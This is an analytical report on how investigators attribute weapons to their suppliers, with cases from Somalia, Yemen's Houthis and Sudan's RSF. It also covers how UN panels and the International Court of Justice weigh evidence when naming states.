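Bahadur's researchers also found 21 rifles with serial numbers beginning EM17 in three towns near Somalia's borders with Kenya and Ethiopia. (They recorded 22, but one rifle was recorded twice because it had moved from Belet Hawo to Dolow.) The selector switches had Russian letters, and all but one of the rifles had a Russian-style rear sight. But the rivet pattern and a double notch near the trigger were typical of Chinese manufacture. Bahadur concluded that these were Chinese Type 56 rifles that somebody had altered to look Russian.

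The false marks were probably meant to raise the price. Somali buyers think Russian rifles are better made, and dealers had added false Russian marks before. If so, the forgery failed, because the asking price averaged $1,500, slightly less than for ordinary Chinese rifles in southern Somalia. A false mark of this kind is evidence of a dishonest seller but doesn't show whether a state supplied the rifle. An investigator who relied on the Russian letters could still wrongly send the trace request to Moscow.

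The false serial numbers may contain some genuine digits. On a normal rifle of this type, the bolt carrier repeats the last five digits of the serial number. Bahadur suggests that the forger kept those five digits and put EM17 in front of them, so that the serial number would still match the bolt carrier. Even if he is right, the five digits would not identify a single rifle. If the full number had eight digits, as on the Type 56-1s from the dhows, up to a thousand rifles could share the last five.

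The digits also suggest that the rifles belong together, a point that Bahadur does not make. On all 21 rifles, the last five digits lie between 00118 and 10839. Unrelated rifles would have endings spread between 00000 and 99999. If every ending were equally likely, the chance that all 21 would be below 10840 is:

0.1084^21 ≈ 5 × 10^−21

That is effectively zero, and it would still be tiny even if low endings were much more common than high ones. Either the rifles came from one stretch of production, perhaps in a single consignment, or somebody renumbered the bolt carriers as well. Either way, one person or workshop probably handled all of them.

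About half of the dealers said the rifles had come from the United Arab Emirates. EM17 could stand for "Emirates 2017", which would make it an owner's stock number and not a forgery, but this is a guess and would not explain the imitation Russian switches. Two of the rifles also had marks from Somalia's National Intelligence and Security Agency, and somebody had tried to scratch the mark off one of them. The agency was therefore probably the last lawful holder of those two rifles, regardless of who numbered them.

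### False labels and genuine marks that mislead

Crates can have false marks too. Conflict Armament Research's *Diversion Digest* (2026) lists a guide to North Korean weapons, updated in 2023, that shows how to recognise their packaging, including false descriptions of the contents. A false description may get a crate past a customs officer who does not open it. But once investigators have seen the same description on several shipments, they can use it to connect the shipments and recognise the sender.

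A wrong label may also have an innocent explanation. Armies and dealers reuse crates, so rockets may be in a box labelled for something else simply because it was empty. And once a guide has published a distinctive label, another smuggler can copy it. Any conclusion drawn from a label therefore needs support from both the contents and the shipping papers.

Genuine marks can mislead. A headstamp describes only the cartridge case, and the Small Arms Survey notes that a different factory may have assembled the finished round in another country and a later year. A rifle may have parts from two countries because an armourer used whatever spares he had. Identification manuals such as the Small Arms Survey's *Documenting Small Arms* therefore tell investigators to examine a weapon's physical features as well as its marks.

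### Rifles altered in Yemen

A gunsmith who repairs or modifies many rifles tends to do it the same way each time, so even unsigned work can identify his workshop. If investigators see the same alteration on rifles for sale in one country and on rifles that have never left a neighbouring country, they have good reason to think that the rifles for sale passed through that neighbour.

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) used alterations to investigate the route of some G3 rifles sold in Somalia. The G3 is a powerful rifle of German design that several countries make under licence. CAR's *The Rise of the G3 Rifle on the Illicit Market in Somalia* (2025) draws on ten years of data and reports a marked increase in these rifles in Somali markets. It concludes that independent gunsmiths in Yemen "almost certainly" modified many of them before traffickers took them to Somalia. This rules out direct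 delivery from the factory to a Somali buyer for those rifles, and adds a stop that no factory record would contain. It does not identify the gunsmiths' customers, and the gunsmiths may not have known where the rifles came from or were going.

Evidence from Somalia fits this route. In June 2021, Bahadur's researchers documented a G3 with the Saudi national emblem at a dealer's in Badhan, in the north. The dealer wanted $2,000 for it and said he had bought it from smugglers who got their weapons in Yemen. The following month, authorities in the semi-autonomous region of Puntland seized 15 more G3s that had come ashore from a fishing boat. At least four appeared to be Saudi-made. The rifles were reportedly for al-Shabaab, the Islamist group fighting Somalia's government.

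Bahadur thinks Saudi Arabia probably supplied the Badhan rifle to its allies in Yemen. When he asked, Saudi officials replied that it was not in their database of firearms licensed to Saudi citizens, but they did not say whether they had exported it. If he is right, the last lawful holder was probably one of the forces fighting the Houthis, but neither the emblem nor the dealer's story shows whether that force sold the rifle, gave it away or lost it in battle.

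## How is a missile or drone attributed when most of its parts are commercial?

A rifle comes mostly from one factory, but a guided missile contains parts from many companies, most of which also sell to civilian customers. Investigators have to work out who made the parts, who designed the weapon, and who assembled and shipped it. They may be in different countries. In July 2023, for example, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) examined the remains of two Geran-2 drones, a version of the Iranian-designed Shahed that is built in Russia.

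### Tracing the parts

To trace a component, investigators take the weapon apart and send trace requests to the companies whose marks are on the parts. They ask each company whether the part is genuine and who bought it.

*Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen* (2020), by Conflict Armament Research (CAR), describes an unusually successful trace of an engine from a Sammad, a long-range drone that the Houthis began using in 2018. A German company, 3W, had made the engine, but somebody had ground off the serial number, and 3W told CAR that it did not have enough information to confirm the supply chain. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen recovered the number. The engine was one of 21 that 3W had exported in June 2015 to a company in Athens, which resold them to a company in Iran even though German law prohibited the resale. Nobody has documented how the engine got from Iran to Yemen.

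Most traces of small electronic parts end much sooner. CAR also asked STMicroelectronics, a chip maker, about a voltage regulator from another Houthi drone. The company confirmed that the part was genuine and dated its shipment to October or November 2009, but had kept no record of the recipient.

Even a good sales record can mislead if the buyer lied about how a part would be used. In north-east Syria, Conflict Armament Research found electromagnetic brakes from an EU company in the steering systems of Turkish-made missiles. The brakes' stated end use was in medical vehicles.

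Date codes are useful even when nobody answers a trace request, because a weapon cannot be older than its newest part. A missile with hundreds of parts has many such dates, compared with only one on a cartridge. CAR examined a North Korean missile that Russia fired at Kharkiv on 2 January 2024 and found from the date codes that more than three-quarters of the components had been made between 2021 and 2023 (Arab News, 2024). The missile was therefore new, and North Korea was still able to buy foreign electronics.

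### What the labels add to the count

*Analysing Houthi Missile Components*, published by Conflict Armament Research (CAR) in May 2026, covers more than 800 missile and drone components from seizures in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. In a passage that The Jerusalem Post quotes, however, CAR attributes all 800 to one cargo, from the dhow Al Sherwa. The National Resistance Forces, a Yemeni force that fights the Houthis, captured the dhow in the summer of 2025. If all the components came from that cargo, they amount to a single observation rather than 800 independent ones.

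CAR could link only 5 per cent of the components, or about 40 of them, to Iranian production. It found the marks of companies with headquarters in at least 16 countries and territories, including Iran. That is more cautious than AlTaher's statement, in *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran*, that the rest of the components came from 16 other countries and territories. A company's headquarters may be far from its factories. CAR's earlier traces had also shown that some components in such weapons were counterfeit, so a company's name on a part doesn't prove that the company made it.

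Even an exact count would reveal little about the supplier. The list also includes the United States, Britain and Ukraine, none of which was arming the Houthis. A low share of Iranian parts is not evidence against Iran being the supplier, because Iran's own weapons depend heavily on foreign electronics. A count also treats a cheap connector and a rocket motor as equal evidence. If a missile has 100 parts and only an Iranian factory could have made five of them, those five are the useful evidence of who supplied it.

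The labels are much better evidence. The components came with codes in a standard format that showed which weapon each one belonged to, and all the missile names in the codes were Iranian. For example, parts for one surface-to-air missile were labelled "358", its Iranian designation, rather than "Saqr", the Houthi name. Rob Hunter-Perkins, CAR's head of research, called the packages "DIY kits", and CAR thinks the codes were probably instructions for assembling the weapons in Yemen.

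The likelihood ratio shows why the labels are stronger evidence than the count of foreign parts. Suppose either an Iranian organisation packed the kits or the Houthis' own buyers did, using parts from the open market. Nearly every kit would contain foreign electronics in either case, so finding them gives a ratio of about 1. Now suppose Iranian packers would put Iranian missile names on 90 kits in 100, and Houthi buyers, some of whom trained in Iran, would do so on 10 in 100. Finding an Iranian name then gives a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 in favour of Iranian packers. The percentages are invented, but the Houthis do prefer their own names. According to The Washington Times (2024), US intelligence reported that they assemble and modify the missiles in Yemen and then repaint them with Houthi names.

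It seems unlikely that the Houthis' enemies added the labels after the seizure. They had a motive, but they would have had to code hundreds of parts consistently and match each one to the right missile. American forces had also photographed "358" labels on navigation units from a different dhow in January 2024, well over a year earlier, so two separate captors would have had to forge labels, though both were hostile to Iran.

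CAR also found electronic components less than two years old, so the kits did not come from an old reserve. None of this identifies the Iranian organisation that packed them or the official who approved the shipment. According to The Maritime Executive's *Iranian Arms Shipment Routes to Houthis Revealed by Large Seizure* (2025), four of the crew described three smuggling routes, one through Djibouti with false papers, and training in camps run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards. But the National Resistance Forces were holding the men when they released these statements, which therefore need the same caution as the confessions in Bahrain.

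### Comparing designs

A missile that has exploded may leave no readable labels, but investigators can still compare the shape and layout of the debris with weapons whose maker is known. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Seized At Sea* (2024) compares photographs of weapons that Iran had displayed with photographs of weapons seized on the way to Yemen and weapons that the Houthis had shown or fired.

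| Iranian weapon | Seized on the way to Yemen | Shown or fired by the Houthis | Features that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor anti-ship cruise missile | Parts, January 2024 | Engine debris from the tanker Strinda, December 2023 | Fin, booster, air intake and nose cone (seized parts); compressor and stator (debris) |
| Qiam ballistic missile | Engines, January 2024 | Debris in Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Combustion chamber, nozzle and turbopumps |
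| 358 surface-to-air missile | Missile, 2020 | Saqr at a parade in Sana'a, September 2023 | Front and rear fins |
| Dehlavieh anti-tank missile | Launchers, January 2024 | None shown | Rail, sight, tripod legs and English markings |

The comparison of the Qiam engines is the most direct. The seized engines resemble the debris of a missile that the Houthis had fired at Riyadh's airport more than six years earlier, so investigators can connect the two without relying on Iranian publicity photographs. The evidence from the Strinda is less direct because analysts matched the debris to an engine that Iran had exhibited in Russia in 2017, and the seized parts to other sections of the same missile. The Iranian design therefore connects the cargo to the attack, but the agency does not show the same part from both.

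The Dehlavieh is an Iranian copy of the Russian Kornet, so its shape alone could point to the wrong country. The agency told them apart partly by their markings, which are in Cyrillic on the Russian launcher and in English on the Iranian one. A forger could easily change the markings, but here they agree with the other evidence.

The Defense Intelligence Agency belongs to the US military, which was fighting the Houthis in the Red Sea when the report came out. The agency chose which photographs to publish and had no reason to include poor matches. Readers can compare the fins and nozzles themselves, but they cannot check where the Americans found each piece or what the agency left out.

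Iran denies arming the Houthis, and the Houthis say they developed the missiles themselves, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Links Missile Parts From Red Sea Tanker Attack to Iranian Suppliers*. But the article says Yemen had no advanced aerospace industry before the war, so the Houthis are very unlikely to have independently designed the same turbopump or compressor layout as Iran's. A workshop in Yemen with Iranian drawings, however, would produce a similar missile. A matching design is therefore much better evidence of who designed the missile than of where it was made.

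### Factory-made and workshop-made drones

Workmanship can help identify a weapon's source when its design cannot. CAR's 2020 study compared eight Qasef-1 drones that United Arab Emirates forces had seized in Yemen. The Qasef-1 is a Houthi drone virtually identical to Iran's Ababil-T.

Seven of the drones had the same construction and matching internal parts. They had printed serial numbers, some of them consecutive, and the handwritten numbers on their internal components corresponded to those on the wings and fuselage. CAR concluded that the drones came from one production line and that someone outside Yemen had supplied them for final assembly. It named Iran as the manufacturer because some of the internal parts also matched those of Iranian-made drones.

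The eighth drone, captured in April 2018, had mostly the same engine and internal components, but its frame was partly crude fibreglass. Someone had written the number 28 on several body parts by hand. The circuit boards and the connections between the motors and the control surfaces were also rougher. CAR suspected that the Houthis had built the frame themselves, perhaps because a frame is much harder to smuggle than a circuit board. Only the workmanship set this drone apart, so an investigator who looked just at the engine and the design would have reached the same answer for all eight.

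CAR also found components in the Houthis' drones that were identical to parts of roadside bombs in Yemen and Bahrain, and to items from the dhow Jihan 1, whose explosives also resembled finds in Bahrain. A match proves less when the part is easy to buy. All eight Qasef-1s used the same model of Hitec servomotor, a small motor that moves the control surfaces, but hobbyists buy servomotors too. A part that only one Iranian company makes would be stronger evidence. In 2023 CAR identified such a company, Sarmad Electronic Sepahan, as the producer of two types of component in drones that Russia had used in Ukraine.

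The UAE helped pay for the 2020 study and was fighting the Houthis when its forces captured the drones, so it may have withheld evidence. But that would not explain the difference between the seven factory-made drones and the home-made eighth, because a government that wanted to blame everything on Iran would have done better to hide the eighth.

### How much do the Houthis make themselves?

The kits CAR documented suggest that the Houthis receive missiles in pieces and assemble them. Century International, part of the American think tank The Century Foundation, gave a different account in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed about 150 officials, experts and confidential sources, studied satellite images and ship-tracking data, and built a database of more than 370 items from almost 140 seizures. They concluded that the Houthis increasingly manufacture weapons in Yemen, using raw materials,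 components and machinery from Iran and from their own purchasing agents abroad.

CAR and Century both accept that the designs are mainly Iranian, that the Houthis import many parts and that they can assemble advanced weapons. Business Standard's *Yemen's Houthis look to build ballistic missiles with Chinese parts* also quotes Century agreeing that the Houthis "cannot yet manufacture highly complex weapons systems". The two organisations differ on how much of the work happens in Yemen and on who buys the parts. In May 2026 CAR thought the evidence pointed to limits on what Houthi industry could do with advanced missiles and drones. Century thought the group had reached a "tipping point" and could build a significant proportion of some weapons from imported components.

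The two accounts differ partly because they rely on different evidence. A study of cargoes seized at sea can show what the Houthis import, but not which parts are made in Yemen. Century's interviews and satellite images can cover local production, but many of its sources are security officials, whose governments have their own reasons to describe the threat as large or small.

Century's figure for captured ballistic missile motors cannot settle whether the Houthis make their missiles locally. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but their opponents have captured only five motors for such missiles, all in one shipment in January 2024. If the Houthis had imported 300 finished motors (the total is a guess), those five would be less than 2 percent. So few captures could mean that the Houthis made some of the motors themselves or used missiles that the Yemeni army owned before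 the war, but smugglers may also have brought in nearly all of the motors without being caught.

CAR moved closer to Century's view in its next report, published on 14 October 2026. It examined equipment from four shipping containers that arrived in Aden from China in June and October 2025, bound for the Houthi port of Hodeidah. The containers held parts for a version of the Kheibar Shekan, an Iranian ballistic missile with a range of about 2,000 kilometres. CAR concluded that the Houthis had "moved beyond simply reassembling Iranian systems" for longer-range ballistic missiles, according to The National's *Houthis make ‘major leap’ building advanced missiles with greater Middle East range* (2026).

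These parts included fin cores, igniters and rear sections of rocket motors, as well as phenolic resin for heat shields. They were not ordinary commercial parts. Fabian Hinz, a senior analyst at CAR, said that a manufacturer would have needed design information about the missile to make them. The combination also pointed to one type of missile, because few other projects would need all of these items in the right shapes and sizes. Individually, the items were weaker evidence, since a resin has many uses and an igniter may fit several rockets.

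In this case, the parts, design and assembly trace to three different countries. Shipping documents identified a Chinese precision-metal company, which CAR did not name, as the producer of the parts. The missile's design is Iranian, and the Houthis apparently meant to assemble it in Yemen. CAR described the purchase as "apparently independent" of Iran-linked supply networks, but someone had to give the company the specifications. If an Iranian official provided them, Iran supplied the design even if it had no part in buying or shipping the parts.

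Outlook India's *Yemen’s Houthis Seek Chinese Missile Components As Regional Tensions Rise* points out that CAR did not establish that China's government had authorised the company's shipments. An embassy spokesman said that China strictly controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, according to Hindustan Times' *Yemen's Houthis seek to build missiles with Chinese parts amid rising tensions*, but he did not directly address the findings. The company may have known what the parts were for, because they were specific to missiles, but may not have known who the final customer was.

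The containers also don't prove that the Houthis have built a working missile. Mint's *The Houthis are building an advanced missile with Chinese parts* reports that Hinz told the Wall Street Journal the group might already be manufacturing it, or might be trying without success. CAR had documented similar custom-made parts for a shorter-range missile, the Sadr, in late 2024, so this was probably not a one-off experiment. Yemen's government, which is at war with the Houthis, seized the containers and released the information about them.

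Debris from missiles the Houthis have fired would be the best evidence on local production. They attacked Saudi Arabia repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, so investigators there should have plenty of it. If fins or motor sections from those missiles match the parts from Aden in dimensions and machining marks, the Houthis have turned the Chinese parts into working weapons. Rough welds and handwritten workshop numbers would suggest local construction, as they did on the eighth Qasef-1. Printed Iranian serial numbers throughout would suggest a kit or a finished missile.

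Raw materials and machinery can also help with attribution. In November 2022 the US Navy seized 70 tons of ammonium perchlorate, a common rocket fuel ingredient, on the way to Yemen. A group that received only finished motors would not need that much, although the chemical can also be used in explosives. To find out who organised the Chinese purchase, investigators would need the company's correspondence, the drawings it worked from and the payment records.

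The disruption of Iran's supply lines offers another way to test whether the Houthis make their missiles locally. In March 2026 Bandar Abbas, the Iranian port that had shipped much of the Houthis' equipment, was under sustained bombardment, and a vessel stopped near Yemen that month carried only copper wire and medicines, according to the Stimson Center. If the Houthis keep firing new missiles long after Iranian deliveries stop, local production becomes more likely. For the first months, though, they could be using up their stocks. Date codes on the debris would help tell new missiles from old ones.

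Attribution may well differ by weapon, because each weapon may have a different supplier. The Houthis, for example, could be making drone frames, trying to build a ballistic missile from Chinese metal, and still assembling anti-aircraft missiles from Iranian kits.

### Drones from a shop

Other armed groups start with drones that anyone can buy. In October 2016, Islamic State killed two Kurdish soldiers with a bomb hidden in a drone. In January 2017, it published a video with nearly a dozen examples of munitions dropped from the air, according to the Combating Terrorism Center (2018). The New Arab's *Killer toys* (2018) records that in 2017 the group published pictures or videos of more than 200 drone attacks.

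Islamic State also seems to have built some drones from scratch. In one of its workshops, CAR found such aircraft and a gyroscope that a Turkish company had sold for the Turkish domestic market, according to Popular Science's *What We Know About ISIS's Scratch-built Drones*. The first sale was therefore in Turkey, but a customer could have bought the gyroscope for a hobby drone and taken it over the border.

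CAR later spent 18 months investigating how Islamic State bought goods for its weapons programmes. It found front companies, false names and people who made purchases on the group's behalf. In such cases, the last lawful holder may be a front company that looks like any other small customer, and the supplier may be a member of the group. Investigators can use serial numbers and sales records to trace the purchase, but they then need payment records, messages and delivery addresses to find out who was behind it.

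In 2017 the Chinese manufacturer DJI tried to stop the misuse of its drones by programming them not to fly over parts of Iraq and Syria. The block was based on a drone's location, so it also affected journalists and forces fighting Islamic State. It did not affect drones that the group had built itself, and owners could avoid it by altering the software or not installing the update. A drone manufacturer can keep some control over its product after selling it, which a rifle factory cannot do, but that control did not show who had supplied the drone.

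A common model reveals little about its supplier. Researchers quoted in Small Wars Journal noted that unrelated groups in unrelated conflicts have the same models. Advanced equipment is not proof of a state sponsor either. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) reports that armed groups in Myanmar build and modify drones with commercial components, openly available instructions and knowledge they share with one another.

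Attribution is also harder because armed groups' drones change quickly. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) studied 245 strikes by armed groups in the Sahel and the Lake Chad basin. In 2023 these groups were dropping improvised bombs from commercial quadcopters. By 2026 they had drones with armour-piercing warheads and drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot stop. One attack used a swarm of 25 drones. An unusual drone can therefore lose its value as evidence within months, whereas the Type 73 machine gun took decades to do so.

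Modifications may remain useful as evidence for longer. Conflict Armament Research's 2026 digest on drones examined how armed groups modify commercial models to improve performance. The same soldering mistake on several home-made bomb releases would point to one workshop, as matching modifications on rifles can. A shared release design is weaker evidence, because two groups can download the same file and print the part without any contact.

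## When is the evidence enough to name a state, and what follows?

Matching parts and labels can suggest a link to a government without showing that it sent anything. Journalists, UN investigators and courts all name states as suppliers, but they require different amounts of proof, so one may reject a finding that another accepts.

### From "made in" to "sent knowingly"

An accusation against a government combines several claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

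| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What could still explain the find |
|---|---|---|
| A factory in state A made the item | Marks, construction, the manufacturer's confirmation | A copied design or a forged mark |
| State B was the last lawful holder | Export licence, delivery certificate, arsenal mark | A later transfer that nobody recorded |
| Someone sent it from B to the group | Flight and shipping records, contracts, payments, witnesses | Capture, theft or retransfer by another country |
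| B's government sent it knowingly | Orders, use of state bases or aircraft, supply that continued after warnings | A corrupt officer, or a company acting for itself |

Investigators often get no further than the first row. For example, Business Standard's *Non-state groups get new arms from states* (2026) reports that Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) ordered 25 Chinese-made FK-2000 anti-aircraft missiles in 2025 from an unknown supplier.

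The last row is the hardest, because outsiders rarely see a government's orders. They have to infer what it knew from the scale of the supply, how long it went on, whose facilities it used and whether the government had been warned. A government that has received photographs of its own weapons in a rebel group's hands can no longer claim it didn't know. If more weapons follow, it is either allowing the losses or unable to stop them.

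### What UN investigators require

The UN's Panel of Experts on the Sudan follows methods that a Security Council working group recommended in 2006. Its members prefer original documents and first-hand observations, look for corroboration from independent sources, and give those they intend to name a chance to reply. Two newspapers that quote the same intelligence official don't corroborate each other, because both rely on one source.

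A government can use its right of reply to correct a mistake, for example by producing a record showing that it sold the weapon to somebody else. A bare denial or silence adds little, because both guilty and innocent governments might respond either way.

The strength of a finding often depends on the standard of proof behind it. The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission for Sudan reports what it has "reasonable grounds to believe". That standard is enough to justify further investigation, but it is well below the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, requires "fully conclusive" evidence when one state accuses another of something as grave as genocide. The same evidence could therefore meet the mission's standard and fall short of the Court's, even if both bodies assessed it correctly.

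Governments can also contest a panel's findings before they are published. The UN Security Council told the Sudan panel to deliver its final report by 13 July 2026, "after discussion with the Committee". This sanctions committee includes all 15 Council members and decides by consensus, so a single member can delay its work. According to the Darfur Women Action Group, Russia once put on hold a panel report that linked the militia leader Musa Hilal to gold sales in Darfur, which also delayed the renewal of the experts' contracts. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that the committee had no chair that month because Council members had not agreed on how to share out such posts.

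The panel submitted its report in July, but the Council did not publish it. According to allAfrica's *UN Report Says UAE Firm Hired Colombian Mercenaries to Fight in Sudan* (2026), the New York Times reported that Bahrain had objected, allegedly at the request of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UAE denied trying to influence Bahrain. Parts of the report have leaked, but readers of a leak get the conclusions in a journalist's words and usually can't check the footnotes.

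### Weapons in the hands of the RSF

The RSF, a paramilitary force, has been fighting Sudan's army since April 2023. Sudan's government and many outside investigators accuse the UAE of arming the RSF, which the UAE denies.

The RSF belonged to Sudan's security forces until the war began, so it could acquire weapons lawfully, and it has since captured more from the army. It also sent fighters to Yemen to serve in the Saudi-led coalition, which included the UAE. An old rifle with Sudanese marks is therefore not evidence of foreign supply. Items that Sudan never had, or that were made after the war began, are more useful.

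The best documented trace concerns 81 mm mortar rounds from Bulgaria. Fighters allied with the army filmed them in November 2024 in a convoy that was apparently supplying the RSF in Darfur. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Bulgaria had told the UN panel it exported rounds with the same markings to the UAE's armed forces in 2019, and that nobody had asked its permission to re-export them. If the identification is right, the UAE was the last lawful holder. A recent delivery to the RSF is more likely than an older one. The 2019 date means the UAE could have issued the rounds to RSF fighters in Yemen, who then took them home, but a force that had been at war for 19 months would probably have fired them by then.

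Amnesty International used the "only known importer" argument in May 2025, much as Jenzen-Jones had with North Korean machine guns. It identified a Chinese AH-4 howitzer in footage from Khartoum and concluded that the UAE had almost certainly re-exported it, because no other country was known to have bought the model. The UAE objected that the gun had been on the international market for nearly a decade. The objection is reasonable, but it would be much stronger if China or another buyer confirmed a second sale.

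British parts are weaker evidence. allAfrica's *UN Accuses UAE of Funnelling British-Made Arms to Militias* reports that Nimr Ajban armoured vehicles seized from the RSF in Khartoum and Omdurman had British-made Cummins engines. The vehicles matter more than the engines because the UAE's state-owned Edge Group builds them. But investigators have also documented the model in Libya and Somalia, so the RSF could have got its vehicles from a Libyan force. The headline attributes the accusation to the UN, but the article relies partly on photographs and dossiers that the UN had received, and it is unclear how much the UN's experts had verified. Britain's Foreign Office replied that it reviews every licence for the risk of diversion, but this does not explain how the engines reached Sudan.

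Earlier, in January 2024, the UN panel had described as credible the allegations that cargo planes from the UAE were bringing weapons for the RSF to Amdjarass, in eastern Chad. The UAE said that the flights carried humanitarian aid. "Credible" meant that the panel took the allegations seriously, but its members had not seen the crates opened. When the panel's next annual report made no such finding, the UAE presented this as proof that there was no substantiated evidence against it. The omission does not clear the UAE, because a panel may leave something out when the evidence is incomplete.

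### The Colombian fighters

The strongest evidence published in 2026 concerns men rather than weapons. *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (Shea, 2026), a Human Rights Watch report, presents evidence that Global Security Services Group (GSSG), a security company in Abu Dhabi, has hired hundreds of Colombian contractors since 2024. They went to Sudan to fight alongside the RSF, and some were in El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, when the RSF captured it in October 2025 and killed large numbers of civilians.

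Witnesses can tell investigators who gave them orders, which can't be learned from a mortar round. According to allAfrica's *Why Isn't the EU Calling Out the UAE for Its Role* (2026), one contractor told Shea that Emirati nationals had trained him at a UAE military base and that he had then left Abu Dhabi "hidden, clandestinely, through the back of the airport". Training at a military base bears directly on whether the government knew, because a private company normally needs official permission to use one. A former mercenary may want to shift blame to his employers, but Human Rights Watch also had contracts, company records and videos whose locations it had checked.

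In September 2026 the fact-finding mission similarly found reasonable grounds to believe that a transnational network had supplied the RSF with weapons, training and foreign personnel. Individuals and entities "operating from, registered in, or linked to" the UAE played a significant role, according to Africanews' *Transnational network fuelling war in Sudan, UN report claims* (2026). In this wording, the mission places the network partly in the UAE but does not accuse the Emirati government of running it.

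Of the countries named, the UAE, Chad and Colombia cooperated with the mission, but Ethiopia, Libya, South Sudan and Somalia gave no substantive response. Reuters' *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (2026) reports that after publication, Somalia acknowledged "gaps" in the information passing between its federal government and its regions, and Chad's ambassador called all the allegations against his country false. *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE insisted it had supplied no arms and had complied with UN sanctions. The mission also found that foreign drones had strengthened Sudan's army, but described this part of its work as preliminary. It may therefore have left the army's suppliers unnamed only because it started investigating them later.

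The UN panel went further in a confidential report that reached the Security Council in early November. It established "conclusively" that GSSG had hired the Colombians, according to Bloomberg's *UAE Backed Colombian Mercenaries Fighting in Sudan, UN Finds*. The panel was less certain about a UAE-linked base at Bossaso in Somalia, where the men stopped for transit and "possible training". Bloomberg also reports that the panel found the UAE itself had helped fund and train the fighters, but the word "conclusively" applies to the finding about GSSG.

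How far this evidence implicates the government depends on its relationship with GSSG. A senior official in the UAE's Presidential Court founded the company, and it provides security for government ministries, according to allAfrica. These ties make it much more likely that officials knew what the company was doing, though a government contractor can also take private work. The UAE says it has investigated the allegations about GSSG and told the panel what it found. Publishing that investigation would help settle whether anyone in government approved the contracts. The evidence is very strong that a UAE company supplied fighters, and strong that the government at least knew. The public evidence on weapons is less complete, because no published document traces a particular shipment from an Emirati store to an RSF unit.

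### Sudan's case at the Court

In March 2025 Sudan sought a binding judgment from the ICJ that the UAE was complicit in genocide, arguing that the UAE had armed the RSF while the RSF was killing the Masalit, a non-Arab people of western Darfur. On 5 May the judges removed the case from the Court's list by nine votes to seven.

The International Court of Justice dismissed Sudan's case against the UAE because it had no jurisdiction. Sudan had relied on an article of the Genocide Convention that lets states bring disputes under it to the Court, but the UAE had excluded that article when it joined. The judges never considered whether the weapons had come from the UAE, so the outcome is not an acquittal. It shows that the Court may be unable to judge a state however good the evidence is.

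### Nicaragua v. United States

The leading judgment on arming rebels is still *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the ICJ decided on 27 June 1986. The United States had armed and trained the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. It said it was helping to defend El Salvador, where Nicaragua was allegedly arming guerrillas, so the judges had to consider both supplies of arms. The United States had withdrawn from the case and did not argue its side at this stage.

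The Court was satisfied that an "intermittent flow" of arms had passed through Nicaragua to El Salvador between July 1979 and the early months of 1981. Part of the evidence came from Nicaragua's own witness, the former CIA analyst David MacMichael, who accepted under questioning that there had been deliveries in that period. For the later years, the judges found too little evidence of supply on any significant scale.

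Although there was proof of an arms flow, the Court found the evidence insufficient to hold Nicaragua's government responsible for any arms in either period. The judges would not presume that a state knows about everything that happens on its territory. They also noted that the United States, with far greater resources, had failed to stop the traffic, so Nicaragua's failure to stop it did not show consent. Judge Stephen Schwebel, an American, dissented and thought the evidence did establish the government's role.

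The majority's reasoning suits small loads that smugglers move at night by boat and mule. It would protect a government much less if the weapons left from an official airport or the fighters trained on a military base, because officials control who enters such places.

The Court then explained that giving weapons or training to another country's rebels violates the ban on intervening in its affairs and may also count as a use of force. Giving only money is intervention but not in itself a use of force. None of this support is an "armed attack", which would allow the victim and its allies to respond with force in self-defence. The American defence would therefore have failed even if Nicaragua's government had itself sent the arms to El Salvador.

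The United States was responsible for arming and training the contras because its own agencies had done so. But the judges held that financing, training and equipping the contras, and even choosing their targets and planning their operations, was not enough to make the United States responsible for their killings and kidnappings. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed those crimes.

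Under this very demanding test, a sponsor that paid for a whole rebel army would be responsible for a massacre by that army only if the sponsor directed the operation. In 1999 the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups. The ICJ rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007 and kept its own.

Under the judgment, three accusations against the UAE over Sudan require different proof. If Emirati soldiers trained the Colombians at a military base, that was the UAE's own conduct, and nobody needs to prove that it controlled the RSF. If GSSG acted alone, an accuser would have to show that the government had instructed, directed or controlled the company. The killings in El Fasher would count as the UAE's acts only if it had effective control of the operations in which the RSF carried them out. A state can also be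 responsible for knowingly helping another state break the law, but the RSF is not a state. Human Rights Watch concluded that the UAE was assisting or substantially contributing to the RSF's capacity to commit serious violations, which is a narrower finding than control.

### Duties to prevent supply

Other rules are easier to break, such as the Security Council's 2004 arms embargo on Darfur, which requires states to take the measures needed to prevent the supply of arms to the warring parties from their territory or by their nationals. The UAE could therefore violate the embargo without sending any weapons itself, if it knew that a company in Abu Dhabi was supplying the RSF and did nothing. A state accused of deliberately supplying arms can answer that a private company was responsible, but this is no defence if the state is accused of failing to prevent the supply.

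The embargo covers only Darfur, which leaves a large gap. A howitzer delivered to Khartoum falls outside it unless someone then takes the gun to Darfur. In October 2026 the Council extended the measures unchanged until 11 December, although the United States wanted them to cover the whole country. China and Russia wanted to keep them confined to Darfur, according to *UN Security Council extends arms embargo in Sudan's Darfur* (Massoud, 2026). *UN Security Council extends Sudan sanctions until 11 December* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the American proposal would also have covered drones and technology with both civilian and military uses.

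The UAE has asked the Security Council to extend the embargo to the whole of Sudan, according to the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan*. This is weak evidence of innocence, because a nationwide embargo would also cut off arms to the army, and a state can safely support a proposal it expects others to block.

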